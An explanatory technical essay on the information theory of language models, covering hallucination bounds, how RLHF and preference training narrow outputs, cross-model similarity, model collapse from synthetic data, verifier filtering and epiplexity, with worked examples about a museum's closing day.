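No pattern predicts a person's birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these *hallucinations*.

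The paper's explanation builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, and uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a training set mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that it would be new to the remaining text. The share of mentions that are of facts appearing only once therefore estimates the share of mentions in further text that will be of facts missing from the training set.

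A model that matches the distribution of its training text will state birthdays about as often as that text does, including birthdays that the training set lacks. For those it can only guess, and 364 out of 365 possible dates are wrong. So its error rate on birthdays should be at least about 20%. The precise version, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

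Here s is the share of training examples that are single mentions, E is the number of wrong answers per question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million examples, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ = 0.18 − δ. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, so the bound is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing.

This argument is about errors on birthdays that appear nowhere in the training set. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a model retaining a birthday that appeared once and getting it right.

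Kalai and colleagues derive the bound from a more general result. Any language model can be used to test whether an answer is valid, by counting the answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. They prove that the model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which this test fails on an even mix of true answers and random false ones. Correct and incorrect spellings are easy to tell apart, so the result is consistent with a model making very few spelling mistakes. But nothing distinguishes a person's true birthday from a false one if neither was in the training set. The test then fails up to half the time, and nearly every birthday the model produces for such people can be wrong.

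The term δ compares the share of training answers above that threshold with the share of the model's own answers above it. If the two shares differed, multiplying the probabilities of all the answers above the threshold by a single factor would lower the cross-entropy loss, and training should normally make such a simple improvement. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors about birthdays but predicts text badly and has a large δ. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucination inevitable only for base models.

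### Assumptions and criticism

The theorem assumes that the training text has no errors, that each answer can be written in only one way, and that test questions come from the same distribution as training questions. It also assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training text contains mistakes or a fact has several wordings. Relaxing the independence assumption may not have the same effect, because real facts are often partly predictable, as with the museums that mostly close on Mondays.

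Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the 2023 version depends on treating all statements absent from the training text as equally likely to be true. "True" here means only that the source of the training text could have produced the statement. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct sentence that Wikipedia doesn't contain would count as a hallucination. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts, such as a birthday, from systematic ones, such as a sum, which follow from rules. Much of what people ask about falls between the two.

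Das and Srivastava also find that the argument does not depend on calibration. Under the same assumptions about unseen statements, any model that gives probability to statements outside its training text will hallucinate with high probability, and more training text alone does not prevent this. This conclusion is more general, but it still depends on the weakest assumption.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship directly in very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records and controlled what share of them appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, false records rose from almost none of the output to about half. This is consistent with the bound because miscalibration rose as well. The coefficients varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns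 rely only on the direction of the effect. They also cut hallucination by up to 40% by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples to make the models overconfident about some true statements.

Missing facts can't account for every such error. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since these appear many times in training text. But they concede that books and articles also tend to appear many times, and that models have been notorious for inventing references. They suggest that a neural network may represent lists of titles poorly. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) finds that in 16% to 47% of hallucinations by instruction-trained models, the model had given substantial probability to the correct concept, and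 that this share rises with model size. In those cases the output was wrong even though the weights held at least part of the fact.

### Facts that were in the text but not in the weights

A model can also recall a fact from its training text unreliably because its weights lack room for it. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) treats this as a separate source of error from facts missing from the training text. Guo and Li work out what form these errors take when the model has been trained on every fact, can reject a statement, and only has to tell true statements from false ones.

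Suppose a model must accept every true statement but may wrongly accept a fraction ε of the false ones. If true statements are rare among plausible ones, the model needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, which is the KL divergence between its scores for true statements and its scores for false ones. For birthdays, 6.6 bits per person reduce ε to 1%. But each person has 364 false dates, so the model accepts an average of 3.6 wrong dates along with the right one. Reducing this to an average of one wrong date takes 8.5 bits, the same number needed to store the date itself.

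Guo and Li prove that, under a logarithmic penalty like the one in pretraining, a model with limited memory does best by giving high confidence to all the facts and the same high confidence to some falsehoods, rather than by becoming vague or losing some facts entirely. They saw this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger models further trained on real ISBNs (book identification numbers). Like the birthday theorem, the proof covers facts without any pattern, which are the hardest case. Still, it gives a reason why a model can be as confident in a wrong detail as in a right one.

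### The entropy of model text and human text

If models lose rare details and keep common patterns, their text might be more predictable than human text. For *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) collected about 100 million words from 18 models by asking them for essays on countries, capitals, apples, animals and physical constants. He estimated how uncertain the next symbol is given up to six symbols of context, then extrapolated to unlimited context. The estimate was 0.62 bits per word for model text at temperatures up to 1.0, compared with 0.72 for written and 1.26 for spoken American English.

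These numbers are too unreliable to support much. An alphabet of 45 symbols allows over 8 billion contexts of length six, far more than the samples could cover, and a context that occurs only once makes the next symbol look certain. This bias alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since it should lower the figures for the smaller human collections most. At a temperature of 1.5, the method also gives negative values, which are impossible for an entropy. The units are doubtful too, because 0.72 bits per word is far below the 3.7 bits per token in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*. The 3.7 figure is only an upper bound on the entropy, but 0.72 looks more like a value per character.

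The choice of texts may matter most, because all the models wrote essays on the same list of topics, while the human collection covers every genre. A fairer comparison would have people write from the same prompts.

Another approach is to score both kinds of text with one model. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) did this with Meta's Llama models. Under the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, human text had lower entropy per word than AI text (1.862 against 1.928). Under the chat version, AI text had slightly lower entropy (1.165 against 1.174). Which kind of text is more predictable therefore depends on the scoring model.

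A sound comparison could show how predictable a body of text is, on average, to an observer with particular expectations, but not how many of its details are true. A base model that matched its training text perfectly would produce text with the same entropy, so a lower figure would be evidence of something else, such as a low temperature, narrow prompts or post-training. Losing details raises entropy. Someone writing with the leaflet in hand has no uncertainty about the museum's closing day, whereas the model in the earlier example has 1.57 bits of uncertainty.

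### Retained facts and filled-in details in one sentence

Grammar, spelling and the usual shape of an answer recur throughout the training text, so the weights retain them very well. A model can therefore write an ordinary sentence even when it lacks a detail the sentence needs. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered that he completed it at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002 and that it was titled "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The university is right and the year is off by one. The title is invented, but it resembles the real one, "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". DeepSeek placed the degree at Harvard in 2005. A reader who didn't know the facts could not have told from the wording of ChatGPT's answer that the university was right and the title was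 wrong.

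## How preference training and reinforcement learning reshape outputs

When a base model's weights lack a detail, its output is a guess, and random sampling determines which guess the reader gets. Suppose a base model is asked which day the museum in Évora closes, and it assigns a probability of 0.5 to Mondays, 0.3 to Tuesdays and 0.2 to Sundays. Its developers then start RLHF, and a rater who happens to have telephoned the museum gives "Tuesdays" a reward of 1 and the other answers 0.

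### The target of RLHF

If training maximized only the average reward, the model would end up giving nothing but the top-scoring answer. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write p for the starting probabilities, q for the new ones, R(y) for the reward of answer y, and β for the weight of the penalty. Training then tries to maximize

Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)]

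The second sum is the KL divergence D(q‖p), with natural logarithms. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best q with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

R(y) − β (ln [q(y) / p(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

and solving for q(y) gives

q(y) = p(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

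where Z is whatever number makes the total 1. The new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it.

With β = 0.5, the factor for the rewarded answer is e², or 7.39.

| Answer | Before | Factor | Product | After |
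|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mondays | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Tuesdays | 0.3 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.76 |
| Sundays | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

These new probabilities score 0.54 on the training objective. The unchanged model would score 0.30, and a model that always answered "Tuesdays" would score 0.40, because the penalty would cancel most of the extra reward. "Mondays" is still two and a half times as likely as "Sundays", since the raters expressed no preference between them.

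RLHF lowers the entropy from 1.49 to 1.00 bits, and the KL divergence from the base model is 0.65 bits. The sister thinks the three days equally likely, so an answer gives her 1.58 bits both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, 0.10 of those bits came from the model's leanings and the rest from the random draw. Afterwards the leanings supply 0.58 bits, so about half a bit that was random variation is now content from the model.

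With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the probability of "Tuesdays" rises further, to 0.9999. The sentence "It closes on Tuesdays" was a random pick from the base model, with a surprisal of 1.74 bits, and its surprisal is now almost zero. The same would have happened if the rater had misheard the museum's staff or just liked Tuesdays, so near-certainty can also reflect a habit instilled by training.

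The formula allows entropy to rise. If the raters had rewarded "Sundays", the least likely answer, with β = 1, entropy would have risen to 1.54 bits. When several answers earn the same reward, their relative probabilities don't change. With a right-or-wrong reward, lowering β therefore brings the target closer to the base model restricted to correct answers, with all its variety among them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network may be unable to represent that target, and that a small β then pushes training towards a model that produces fewer and fewer of the correct answers. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

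### How much information the reward carries

The rater's telephone call may have produced information that appears nowhere in the training text. The raters' feedback F gives the fact about the museum a second way into the weights, so the limit on what an output can convey becomes I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; X, D, F). A program that runs a model's code or checks its arithmetic can also supply such feedback.

The second route is narrow. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman estimates its capacity for *policy-gradient* methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. In one *episode*, the model produces a complete output and receives a single score. Training then changes the weights by

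G = S × Adv

where S is the direction in which to move the weights to make that output more likely, and the *advantage*, Adv, is how far the score exceeded what was expected. Anyone with the model could calculate S without knowing the score, so only the advantage carries news about the reward function R. By the data processing inequality,

I(G; R | history) ≤ I(Adv; R | S, history) ≤ H(Adv)

where the history is the training so far. If the score only marks the output as right or wrong, an episode provides at most 1 bit, even if the output runs to thousands of tokens.

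In the museum example, a verdict of right or wrong provides a little less than 1 bit on average. Suppose the base model's probabilities of 0.5 for Mondays, 0.3 for Tuesdays and 0.2 for Sundays are also the correct probabilities for the actual closing day. A verdict then provides 1 bit if the model answers "Mondays", 0.88 bits for "Tuesdays" and 0.72 bits for "Sundays". Weighted by how often the model gives each answer, the average is 0.91 bits, but identifying the day takes 1.49. If "Mondays" is marked wrong, for example, Tuesdays and Sundays both remain possible.

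In one of Schulman's experiments, training on about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each could supply at most 320,000 bits, or one bit per attempt. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million episodes, which at the same rate could supply at most 5.3 million bits. Schulman puts the typical loss on training text at around 1 bit per token, so about 5 million tokens of text would supply the same amount of information, and pretraining uses trillions of tokens.

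These are upper limits. For example, a model that fails every attempt always gets the same score and learns nothing from it. Schulman also warns that other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more information per episode. In RLHF, the scores usually come from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict raters' judgments. The number of human judgments also limits the information available, since a choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit.

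Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour a lot even though the reward carries little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, suggests that this is possible because every bit of the reward is about success. Pretraining supplies far more bits, but most of them are about predicting tokens that don't matter to the task. The post reports large gains after as few as ten training steps. It also says that this works only if the base model already succeeds some of the time, and that the reward could never teach a model a language from scratch. Selecting a behaviour that the base model shows once in a thousand attempts takes only about 10 bits. If the behaviour is general, such as opening with a cheerful acknowledgement, those bits affect the answer to almost every prompt.

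### Raters' preference for familiar text

The rater with the telephone moved probability towards an answer the base model had thought less likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters more often push the other way, because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They represent the reward as true quality plus a bonus for typical text:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p(y)

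Putting this into the RLHF formula gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. This leaves the base model's distribution raised to a power above 1, which acts like a lower temperature. With α and β both at 0.5, the power is 2, and the probabilities of three equally good answers change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The entropy falls to 1.23 bits even though the raters know nothing that the base model didn't.

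To check whether the bonus exists, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the answer with higher probability under a base model tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

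However, part of α could reflect good writing, because among equally correct answers, a clear, well-organized one may be both more probable and more helpful. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, so combining them with a developer's β would not give the true exponent for a whole answer. If the bias is real, a better reward model won't remove it, because the reward model would be reproducing the raters' preferences accurately. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and adds that the effect persists as preference data grows.

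Repetition can come from stories in the post-training data as well as from raters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a story pattern involving a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

### From a random pick to a near-certain answer

When a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few possibilities, researchers call it *mode collapse*. *Verbalized Sampling* opens with an example in which a model is asked five times for a joke about coffee and tells the same one every time.

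Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the effect by telling models which distribution to sample from. When they asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with 0.3, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%. Yet GPT-4o gave 0.7 and 0.3 when they asked it to describe the first distribution in a single answer, so the alternatives remain in the weights even when repeated sampling never produces them.

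OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so Jang and colleagues tested open models to find out what post-training had contributed. They measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the requested one. Averaged over five tasks, the distance was 0.20 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.54 for the instruction-trained version. Instruction-trained models in the Llama and Mistral families were also further from the requested distribution than their base versions. A version of Qwen2.5 with trillions of extra training tokens but no instruction training scored 0.17, so additional training alone does not cause the larger distance.

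They then subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's and added the difference back to the base model in increasing amounts, keeping the prompt unchanged. As they added more, the probability of Qwen2.5's top answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95, lowering its surprisal from 0.76 bits to 0.07. In OLMo-2, the probability rose only from 0.40 to 0.55.

Base models aren't reliable samplers either. All three failed on both of the more complicated five-way distributions. Jang and colleagues found similar behaviour outside weighted-coin tasks, which hardly anyone gives a chatbot. When GPT-4o answered opinion surveys in the role of a described person, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of the combinations of person and question.

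### Branching factor

For longer texts, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the *branching factor*, the effective number of choices at each token:

B = exp(H/N)

H is the entropy of the whole output, measured with natural logarithms, and N is its length in tokens. A model that always sampled from four equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 4.

Yang and colleagues sampled 50 outputs per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, before and after instruction and preference training. The branching factor was 2 to 5 times lower overall in the trained models. At the first positions of an output, it could fall from 12 to 1.2 (from 3.6 to 0.26 bits per token). These figures leave out the least likely tokens, because the sampling kept only the top 90% of the probability. Training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or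 the amount of detail in the prompt did.

The drop at the start matters most because every later token depends on the early ones. Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mainly teaches a model to begin responses in certain ways, such as with "Sure", and that the base model already contains predictable continuations of such openings. To test this, they had a large base model generate text, with a small instruction-trained model supplying a single word wherever the base model's top choice had a low probability. Most of these interventions came early, and the branching factor fell as it does after training. The design may have caused some of that fall, since the small model intervenes where the base model is uncertain. But the result fits the estimate that reinforcement learning can supply few bits, because steering a model into something it can already do takes little information.

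The branching factor also falls as a text gets longer, in both base and trained models. This happens even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then declined again. Comparisons between models therefore have to use matching positions in the text, or an effect of length may look like an effect of training.

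When a model has few plausible continuations left, the settings that control randomness have less effect. On a set of science and mathematics questions, the base version of Llama-3-70B lost 19% of its accuracy between the default settings and the most random ones, while the instruction-trained version lost 3%. Training doesn't make every model insensitive to these settings, however. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still lost 20%, compared with 31% for its base model.

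Studies disagree about which stage of post-training narrows outputs the most. The first stage is usually *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) often follows, training the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor by 42% and DPO lowered it by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 26% compared with 15% for supervised fine-tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it.

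*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two versions of a model, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three kinds of training. Think lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct lost most of its diversity during DPO. Reinforcement learning, the final stage, made Think's output more diverse in meaning on most tasks, but on school mathematics problems it reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. Since the same method can have opposite effects, the data and the task probably matter more than the algorithm. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that some models are more diverse than the data they should match.

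### Similar answers from different models

If post-training concentrated each model on different answers, readers could recover some variety by asking several models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* by collecting 50 responses from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and compared these on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity among one model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-request combinations. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o also shared phrases in describing an iPhone case, which is more surprising because they belong to different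 model families.

With overlap like this, the ten answers from the sister's friends would not be ten independent reports, even if each friend used a different model.

Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the similarity open, but mention shared data, training on other models' output and alignment as possible causes. Their results therefore can't show how much of the similarity comes from post-training. The size of the similarity is also disputed. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two relevant answers to one request will share a topic and vocabulary. They took pairs of the original responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between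 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains when measured against this baseline.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where responses clustered around "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In the original data, 90.2% of responses used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of 750 responses, with the rest spread across many rarer images. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

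People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that matched human writing perfectly might make the comparison just as often. Settling that would require human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some in a small online pilot but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Output length and differences in meaning

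A branching factor describes a typical step and ignores how many steps there are. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, propose a measure of the whole output, *Canopy Entropy*. They add up the entropy of every next-token choice, including the choice to stop, and average the total over many outputs. They prove that this equals the joint entropy of the output's length N and its text Y, given the prompt X:

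H(N, Y | X) = H(N | X) + H(Y | N, X)

Like Yang and colleagues, they find that post-training lowers the branching factor, for all three models on all four tasks. Canopy Entropy also fell by between 27% and 97% in mathematics, coding and sentence completion, but the results in story writing were mixed. The table gives Canopy Entropy in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), and the average lengths are Canopy Entropy divided by the reported entropy per token.

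| Story writing, before → after | Branching factor | Canopy Entropy | Implied length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.03 → 2.11 | 445 → 454 | 350 → 550 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.24 → 3.07 | 1,320 → 471 | 660 → 440 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.68 → 2.16 | 692 → 892 | 330 → 1,120 |

After training, Gemma's stories are much more predictable per token but over three times as long, so their total entropy rises by 29%. Qwen's increase is within the margin of error. Llama's stories become both shorter and more predictable, and their total entropy falls by 64%. These results don't contradict Yang and colleagues, because a longer story can be more predictable at every word and still have more possible versions.

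Many of those versions may differ only in wording. To find out how much token-level randomness affects meaning, Cheng and colleagues took 100 outputs per prompt and measured the average distance between their embeddings. They related this distance to the entropy per token, controlling for length and task. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy per token raised the diversity of meaning by 0.688 in base models and 2.011 in trained ones, on a log-odds scale. A given amount of extra randomness therefore goes with a much larger difference in meaning in trained models. One reason may be that some of the randomness in base models leads them off the task. When given a story request, they often continued the request as if it were part of a text instead of answering it.

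Trained models have less entropy per token than base models, and at the average entropy and length their outputs were less diverse in meaning (the coefficient is −0.325). The steeper slope therefore doesn't imply that their outputs are more varied overall. The slope also describes a correlation across prompts and models, and nobody varied the randomness directly to test its effect on meaning.

The result also depends on embeddings, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that embedding similarity is only a modest guide to whether two responses express the same idea. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that stories by post-trained models had become more alike in meaning when measured by embeddings, but were still distinct according to a test of logical relations between texts.

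## What training on model-written text adds and removes

Jiang and colleagues mention training on other models' output as one possible reason why different models give such similar answers. Developers use a great deal of this model-written training text, called *synthetic data*. It adds steps between the world and the reader, because one model's weights must encode a fact correctly and its random draws must produce that fact in the text before the next model can learn it from there.

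### How rare cases disappear

Suppose 1% of small museums close on Thursdays, and a model gives Thursdays exactly that probability. The model writes 100 sentences, each about the closing day of a different museum, and a second model trains only on those sentences. The chance that none of them mentions Thursdays is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If none does, and the second model matches its training text perfectly, it will give Thursdays a probability of zero, and so will every later model trained the same way on the previous model's output.

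If Thursdays do appear, the second model may give them 1%, 2% or more, depending on how many times they appear. A third model then trains on 100 sentences from the second, and so on. The chance that Thursdays have disappeared is 0.53 after two rounds and about 0.84 after ten.

Because sampling isn't biased against rare cases, the average share of Thursdays over many such chains would stay at 1%. A few chains in which Thursdays became common would balance the many that lost them. But a chain can't recover a closing day once it has lost it, so every chain eventually has only one day left, and in 99% of chains that day won't be Thursday.

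Shumailov et al. (2024) named this process *model collapse* in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare cases disappear in early collapse, and by late collapse the output has little variety and no longer resembles the original data. Each generation of models passes its errors on to the next. Finite sampling is the main source of these errors, but they can also arise when a model is too simple for its data (one bell curve can't fit data with two peaks) or when training doesn't find the best weights.

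They tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, with a collection of Wikipedia articles. Training on the real articles lowered the model's *perplexity* (2 to the power of the average surprisal per token, in bits) from 115 to 34. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next generation of the model on the result. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points over the generations. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text each time, the model became only slightly worse.

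Later generations produced more text that was highly probable under the first model, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced, so the chain was adding errors as well as losing variety. Some of the narrowing may come from beam search, which Shumailov and colleagues used to generate the text. Beam search looks for high-probability continuations instead of drawing at random.

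### Keeping earlier text

Thursdays disappear from the museum chain because each round's sentences replace those from the round before. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists several responses to this set-up, including work by Gerstgrasser and others, who found that errors stay bounded if data accumulate.

The museum example shows why. Let v be the variance that one round of 100 sentences adds to the share of Thursdays. If each round replaces the last, ten rounds add almost 10v. If every round's sentences stay in the pool, those from round k make up only 1/k of it, so they add at most v/k². The total can never exceed

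v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = 1.64v

however long the chain runs. Once Thursdays are in the pool, they also can't disappear from it.

Adding fresh real text does more, because it can restore what the chain has lost. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) describes a simple case in which a share α of each round's training data comes from the real distribution. Without sampling noise, the fraction of the initial error that remains after t rounds is (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_t). If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, this equals 1/(t + 1), so the error shrinks towards zero even though the share of real text does too. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its initial size. Zenil and colleagues use this result to correct the claim that every round needs some minimum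 share of real data.

Other work is less reassuring. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that stability depends on a high enough proportion of real data, and Yi and colleagues cite a finding that even a small proportion of synthetic data can hurt performance. Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. A chain of models whose errors stay bounded hasn't collapsed by one definition, but its models may still be worse than one trained only on real text.

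### Filtering with a verifier

Developers usually discard some model output before training on the rest, using a person, a program or another model as a *verifier*. Yi and colleagues study this filtering mathematically in linear regression, where the model is a set of coefficients and the verifier accepts or rejects each data point according to its own, possibly wrong, estimate of those coefficients.

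A single number can illustrate their main result. Suppose the average ticket at a small museum costs €10, and a model trained on a few real prices estimates €14. The model generates prices scattered around €14, and a verifier rejects those too far from €11. It rejects more of the high prices than the low ones, so a model trained on the rest gives a lower estimate. Repeating this brings the estimate to €11, which is much closer to the true average than €14, but the same filter would have worsened a starting estimate of €10.20. A stricter verifier changes how quickly the estimate reaches €11, but not the final value.

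Yi and colleagues saw the same early gains when they trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. Its digits degraded badly without a verifier, but with one they came to look about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 images in the collection. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) also finds that, under suitable conditions, training on verified predictions can improve on the initial model without more real data.

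### The outside-signal criterion

The retrained generator improved because the verifier knew something about digits that the generator didn't. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, turn this into a general condition. Write A for what the model should learn about, θ for the current weights, θ′ for the weights after another round of training, and V for any signal from outside the model, such as a verifier's verdicts. The data processing inequality then gives

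I(A; θ′) ≤ I(A; θ) + I(A; V | θ)

The last term is the information that the signal carries about A beyond what the weights already contain. If a model trains only on its own output, with no outside signal, this term is zero and the model's information about A can't increase. The random draws add no information about A by themselves, because they are independent of it, but they produce varied candidates, and the better ones can be selected using an outside signal.

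A signal stops being external if it changes along with the model. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that developed its own criteria for good answers and was trained repeatedly on its own previous verdicts. The answers it judged stayed the same, but it accepted fewer of them each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them. The researchers report this from ongoing work and give no figures.

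Another judge scored 1,000 answers 16 times each against a fixed written rubric. Its verdicts on every rubric item stayed the same across all 16 runs for only 24% of the answers. Training with it still worked, which Li and colleagues attribute to random errors cancelling out. Systematic errors don't cancel out, as a third case shows. All the correct solutions used to train a judge came from Google's Gemini, and all the incorrect ones came from Xiaomi's MiMo, which writes more tersely. The judge learned to recognize length and style instead of correctness until the team balanced the sources. So a developer can use the criterion to tell whether information can enter, but not whether the model will learn the right thing from it.

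The outside signal can also come from another model. Gan and Liu (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, point out that text from a well-trained model can give a student model information that was in neither the prompt nor the example data. In their illustration with clusters of points, the real examples cover only some of the clusters the student needs to learn, while the generating model covers all of them, plus a few that don't belong. The student can learn the missing clusters from the synthetic data, but it may also learn the spurious ones.

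### Epiplexity and what computation adds

Shannon's measures rest on the assumption that someone with the data can work out everything that follows from them, however much computation that takes. On that assumption, a person who knows the rules of chess already has all the information about which openings are strong. Finzi and colleagues object that this ignores the purpose of learning. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, started with the rules and no human games, and training produced megabytes of useful strategy in its weights.

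Finzi and colleagues propose to measure information for an observer with limited computing power. Among all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data D within a time limit T, they take the program P* that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(D)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E[log₂ 1/P(D)] is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, S_T(D), which measures the structure the observer can learn. The average number of bits needed to encode the data using P* is the *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(D), which measures what still looks random to that observer. A string of random letters has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, since a very short program describes it as well as any other. A string like "abababab" has little of either.

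Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate these quantities by training neural networks. Their simpler method adds up the excess of the training loss over the final model's loss. Suppose a model trains on five batches of 1,000 tokens, with losses of 5, 3, 2.5, 2 and 2 bits per token, and the final model's loss would be 2 on every batch. The estimated epiplexity is the total excess, (3 + 1 + 0.5) × 1,000 = 4,500 bits. The remaining 2 bits per token are time-bounded entropy. A more rigorous method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives estimates several times lower, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

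Finzi and colleagues used *elementary cellular automata* to test whether computation can create learnable structure. Each is a row of cells with values of 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets every cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. They applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens of data for each rule.

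| Rule | A cell's next value | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low | Quickly levels off |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Maximal | Almost none | Doesn't fall |
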